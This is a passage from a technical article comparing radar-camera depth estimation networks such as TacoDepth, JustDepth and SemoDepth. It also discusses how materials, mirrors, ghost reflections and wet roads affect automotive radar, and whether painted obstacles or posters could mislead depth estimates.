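*Depth Estimation From Camera Image and mmWave Radar Point Cloud* (2023) deals with this by matching each radar point to the pixels it probably came from, which gives a partly filled depth map to combine with the photograph. In *TacoDepth* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues left out the intermediate map. Their network compares each point only with pixels in a vertical band around it and learns how much weight to give each match. When they changed the heights of some points, the network still matched them to the right regions. It gave very little weight to a false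 point in the sky.

*JustDepth* (Yun, Kim and Lee, 2026) discards the measured height. It keeps the nearest distance in each image column and copies it to every row, and the network learns which rows that distance fits. With 100 radar points and 1,600 columns, at least 93% of the columns have no distance. If a parked car stands in front of a mural, the columns they share keep only the car's distance.

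Radar can also anchor an existing depth network, in ways similar to those used with LiDAR. *MetricAnything* (2026) supplies the points as a prompt. Rim and colleagues instead fit one curve per image:

D = c₀ + c₁·z + c₂·z² + … + c₈·z⁸

Here z is the depth network's output at a pixel, and a second network calculates the nine coefficients from the radar points and the depth map. Unlike a single scale and shift, the curve can stretch some distances and compress others. But pixels with the same z always get the same final depth. If the depth network places both a picture of a corridor and a real building at 50 m, no coefficients can bring the picture closer without moving the building too.

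### What radar adds on ordinary streets

SemoDepth, the network that Hou and Ohtsuki published in May 2026, uses radar to control how information spreads across the image. It first turns the photograph into five grids of features, from fine to coarse. A separate network compares the radar points with one another and puts the results into a matching grid. On the two coarsest grids, the program then moves across the whole image in four directions, updating a memory h at each position t:

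hₜ = Āₜ·hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ·xₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

The image features xₜ enter the memory, and yₜ is the output. Radar adjusts both Cₜ, which controls what the memory passes on, and a step size, which controls how quickly older information fades. The radar features never enter the memory. On the middle grid, the program does the same, but only in windows around the radar points. On the two finest grids, radar only scales and shifts the image features. The last layers convert the result to metres.

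The table compares the mean depth error with and without radar on nuScenes.

| Method | Maximum distance | Without radar (mm) | With radar (mm) | What "without radar" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 m | 2,474 | 1,713 | A simpler camera-only network |
| Rim and colleagues | 80 m | 2,130 | 1,408 | UniDepth alone |
| Hou and Ohtsuki | 80 m | 1,327 | 1,285 | The same network with its radar input removed |

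The first two comparisons change more than the radar. Rim and colleagues also trained their addition to UniDepth on nuScenes, and when they limited it to one scale and one shift, the error was 2,157 mm, no better than UniDepth alone. The third comparison changes only the input, and the error rises by 3.3%, which shows that SemoDepth relies little on radar. Another design might get more from the same points. When Hou and Ohtsuki removed the radar input from a comparison network that mixed radar into the image features earlier, its error rose by 155%.

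Even average errors can mislead, because they are measured against LiDAR. When Yun and colleagues stopped rotating the training images, their error within 70 m fell from 1,674 to 794 mm, but the depth maps had strong horizontal stripes that copied the LiDAR's scan lines.

Hou and Ohtsuki also tested faulty radar data. Adding twice as many false points as real ones raised SemoDepth's error by 1.4%, compared with 33.6% for the other network. Adding random errors to the measured distances, with a standard deviation of 5 m, changed each network's error by at most 0.2%. Hou and Ohtsuki conclude that both networks depend more on where the points are than on their exact distances.

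This tolerance helps with false points but could hurt with a poster. If errors of 5 m hardly affect the depth map, a few correct distances on the poster may not fix the map either. Points that all indicate the same wall might have more influence than random errors, which partly cancel out.

### Paper, plastic, foam and masonry

Ink doesn't change the distance that radar measures, but the material it's printed on determines how much of the signal returns. The table shows the share of power that a single surface reflects when the signal hits it at a right angle, according to *Radar Principles*, a guide by the radar manufacturer Acconeer.

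| Material | Power reflected |
|---|---|
| Fabric | 2.9% |
| Wood | 4.6% |
| Plaster | 5.9% |
| Concrete | 11% |
| Phone glass | 20% |
| Water | 28% |
| Metal | 100% |

These values are for 60 GHz, and car radar works at about 77 GHz. The difference should be small for building materials, because their reflection depends mainly on relative permittivity, a measure of how a material responds to an electric field. ITU's *Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025) reports that relative permittivity shows no trend with frequency for almost all of these materials. The figure for water does not account for absorption, so it is probably too low.

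Measurements at other frequencies show the same broad pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection Characteristics Measurements of Indoor Wireless Link in D-Band*, tested wood, plexiglass, plasterboard, concrete and brick at 110 to 170 GHz. Most reflections had less than 30% of the original amplitude, or 9% of the power. *On Unified Vehicular Communications and Radar Sensing* (2019) reports a reflection loss of 0 to 5 decibels for aluminium, which means it reflected about a third or more of the power. Glass and hard plastic reflected less.

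Paper is much thinner than the radar wavelength λ, so the reflections from its front and back largely cancel. For a thin sheet of thickness t and permittivity ε, the reflected share is roughly

R ≈ (π·(ε − 1)·t/λ)²

A paper poster 0.1 mm thick reflects about 1.3% of the radar power that reaches it, if paper has the same permittivity as wood, 2.4. This weak reflection hardly matters when the poster is on a concrete wall, because the concrete returns a stronger signal from almost the same distance. If the poster hangs in front of an open space, the radar may record only an object behind it.

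A plastic sign is harder to predict because the reflections from its front and back can cancel or reinforce each other, depending on the sheet's thickness. *Small Distance Increment Method for Measuring Complex Permittivity With mmWave Radar* (2024) reports a measured permittivity of 2.60 for acrylic, so one surface reflects 5.5% of the incoming power. At 77 GHz, a sheet 1.2 mm thick would reflect almost nothing, but one 1.8 mm thick would reflect about 20%.

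Foam is mostly air, so even with a permittivity of 1.1, each face would reflect less than 0.1% of the radar power. *Impact of common indoor materials on 77–81 GHz mmWave radar performance* (2026) also found that radar passes through foam with little loss. The styrofoam wall in Rober's test, which LiDAR detected, might therefore have been a weak radar target unless its supports contained metal.

The angle of the surface can matter more than the material. A surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are lower than

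h = λ/(8·cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the wave and a line perpendicular to the surface. For radar hitting a surface squarely, h is 0.5 mm, so paper, smooth plaster and sheet metal all act as mirrors. For typical LiDAR light, h is only about 0.0001 mm. Paper is rough at that scale and scatters some light back from almost any angle. A metal billboard that squarely faces a car therefore gives a strong radar return, but if it is turned by 10 degrees, it reflects most of the wave 20 degrees to the side.

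### Mirrors and ghost targets

A household mirror has a metal layer behind the glass, so it reflects radar as well as light. In the earlier example of a mirror 3 m away, radar can measure 5 m to the reflected lamp, as LiDAR does. That measurement matches the output of a network that predicts the depth of the reflected room.

Radar can still detect the mirror where the wave hits it at a right angle and comes straight back, or where the frame scatters the wave. However, a depth network may not learn to use these points, because the methods described here train against LiDAR. Yun and colleagues also train their network to trust radar points that agree with LiDAR. At a mirror, this training could favour the false distance of 5 m over the correct 3 m.

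Clear glass reflects part of the radar wave and lets part through, so a shop window can produce separate points for the pane, an object behind it and an object reflected in it.

Walls that don't look like mirrors to a camera can also cause these false points, or ghosts. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) warns that reflections from vertical walls easily lead to false detections. Suppose a car drives parallel to a smooth wall 4 m to its side, and a pedestrian stands still 6 m straight ahead. The path from the radar to the pedestrian via the wall is 10 m long. If the wave takes this path both ways, the radar records a ghost at 10 m. If it takes this path one way and the direct path the other, the ghost is at (10 + 6)/2 = 8 m.

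Relative speed can reveal some of these ghosts. If the car moves at 10 m/s, the 8 m ghost approaches at 8 m/s. A stationary object straight ahead would approach at 10 m/s, so when the ghost's signal arrives from that direction, the ghost seems to be moving. The 10 m ghost approaches at 6 m/s, exactly as a stationary object in its direction would, so its speed doesn't reveal that it is false.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) reports a precision of about 53% and a recall of about 56%, so almost half of the detections were wrong and the detector missed about 44% of the labelled ghosts. The training data had no labels for a second type of ghost, which caused further false detections. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* later added detailed labels for several types.

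The false points that Hou and Ohtsuki added had random positions and distances, so many probably contradicted the photograph. A ghost in a mirror is harder to reject, because the photograph also shows an object in that direction, and the object appears to be at the same distance.

### Dry and wet roads

For radar, even a dry road is much like a mirror. If the radar is half a metre above the road, its waves reach the surface 10 m ahead at such a shallow angle that a road with bumps of up to almost 10 mm counts as smooth. Concrete has a permittivity of 4, so the reflection formulas for puddles, with n² = 4, give a reflected power of 63% or 89%, depending on the direction in which the wave vibrates. Most of the reflected power travels forward, away from the radar. Radar is therefore unlikely to provide a distance for a street painting, and the lack of a return doesn't show that a painted obstacle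 is flat.

Water fills the gaps in the road's texture and makes it smoother, but this probably affects the radar less than the camera. In the earlier example, a puddle 10 m away reflects a building 40 m away, and a depth network mistakes the puddle for a pit. The radar measures 40 m to the building, which is in the same image columns as the puddle. If the radar can't measure height, the 40 m reading could also fit a pit. A trained network would probably assign it to the building, as it would on a dry street, but the puddle would still lack a correct distance.

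SemoDepth's average error was 1,177 mm by day and 1,682 mm in rain, but these averages don't separate errors caused by puddles from those caused by spray or blurred images. They were also measured against LiDAR, which can itself be wrong in rain.

### When only the radar detects an obstacle

If a metal wall had a road painted on it, the radar would detect a stationary object while the camera showed open road. But bridges, overhead signs and metal covers in the road also produce stationary returns. A car travelling at 40 mph approaches both a wall and a distant overhead sign at about 18 m/s, so relative speed can't distinguish them. A radar that measures height can help, because the wall, unlike the sign, reaches the ground.

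Radar-based cruise control has traditionally ignored many stationary returns at higher speeds to avoid braking unnecessarily. Carmakers publish little about what their current software does when the camera doesn't confirm a radar return. Dolgov describes how Waymo combines its sensors but doesn't say whether a stationary radar return alone would make the car brake.

The research networks have to make the same choice for each pixel. A correct radar return from a painted wall conflicts with the photograph, as the false point in the sky did, so a network trained on ordinary streets could reject it too.
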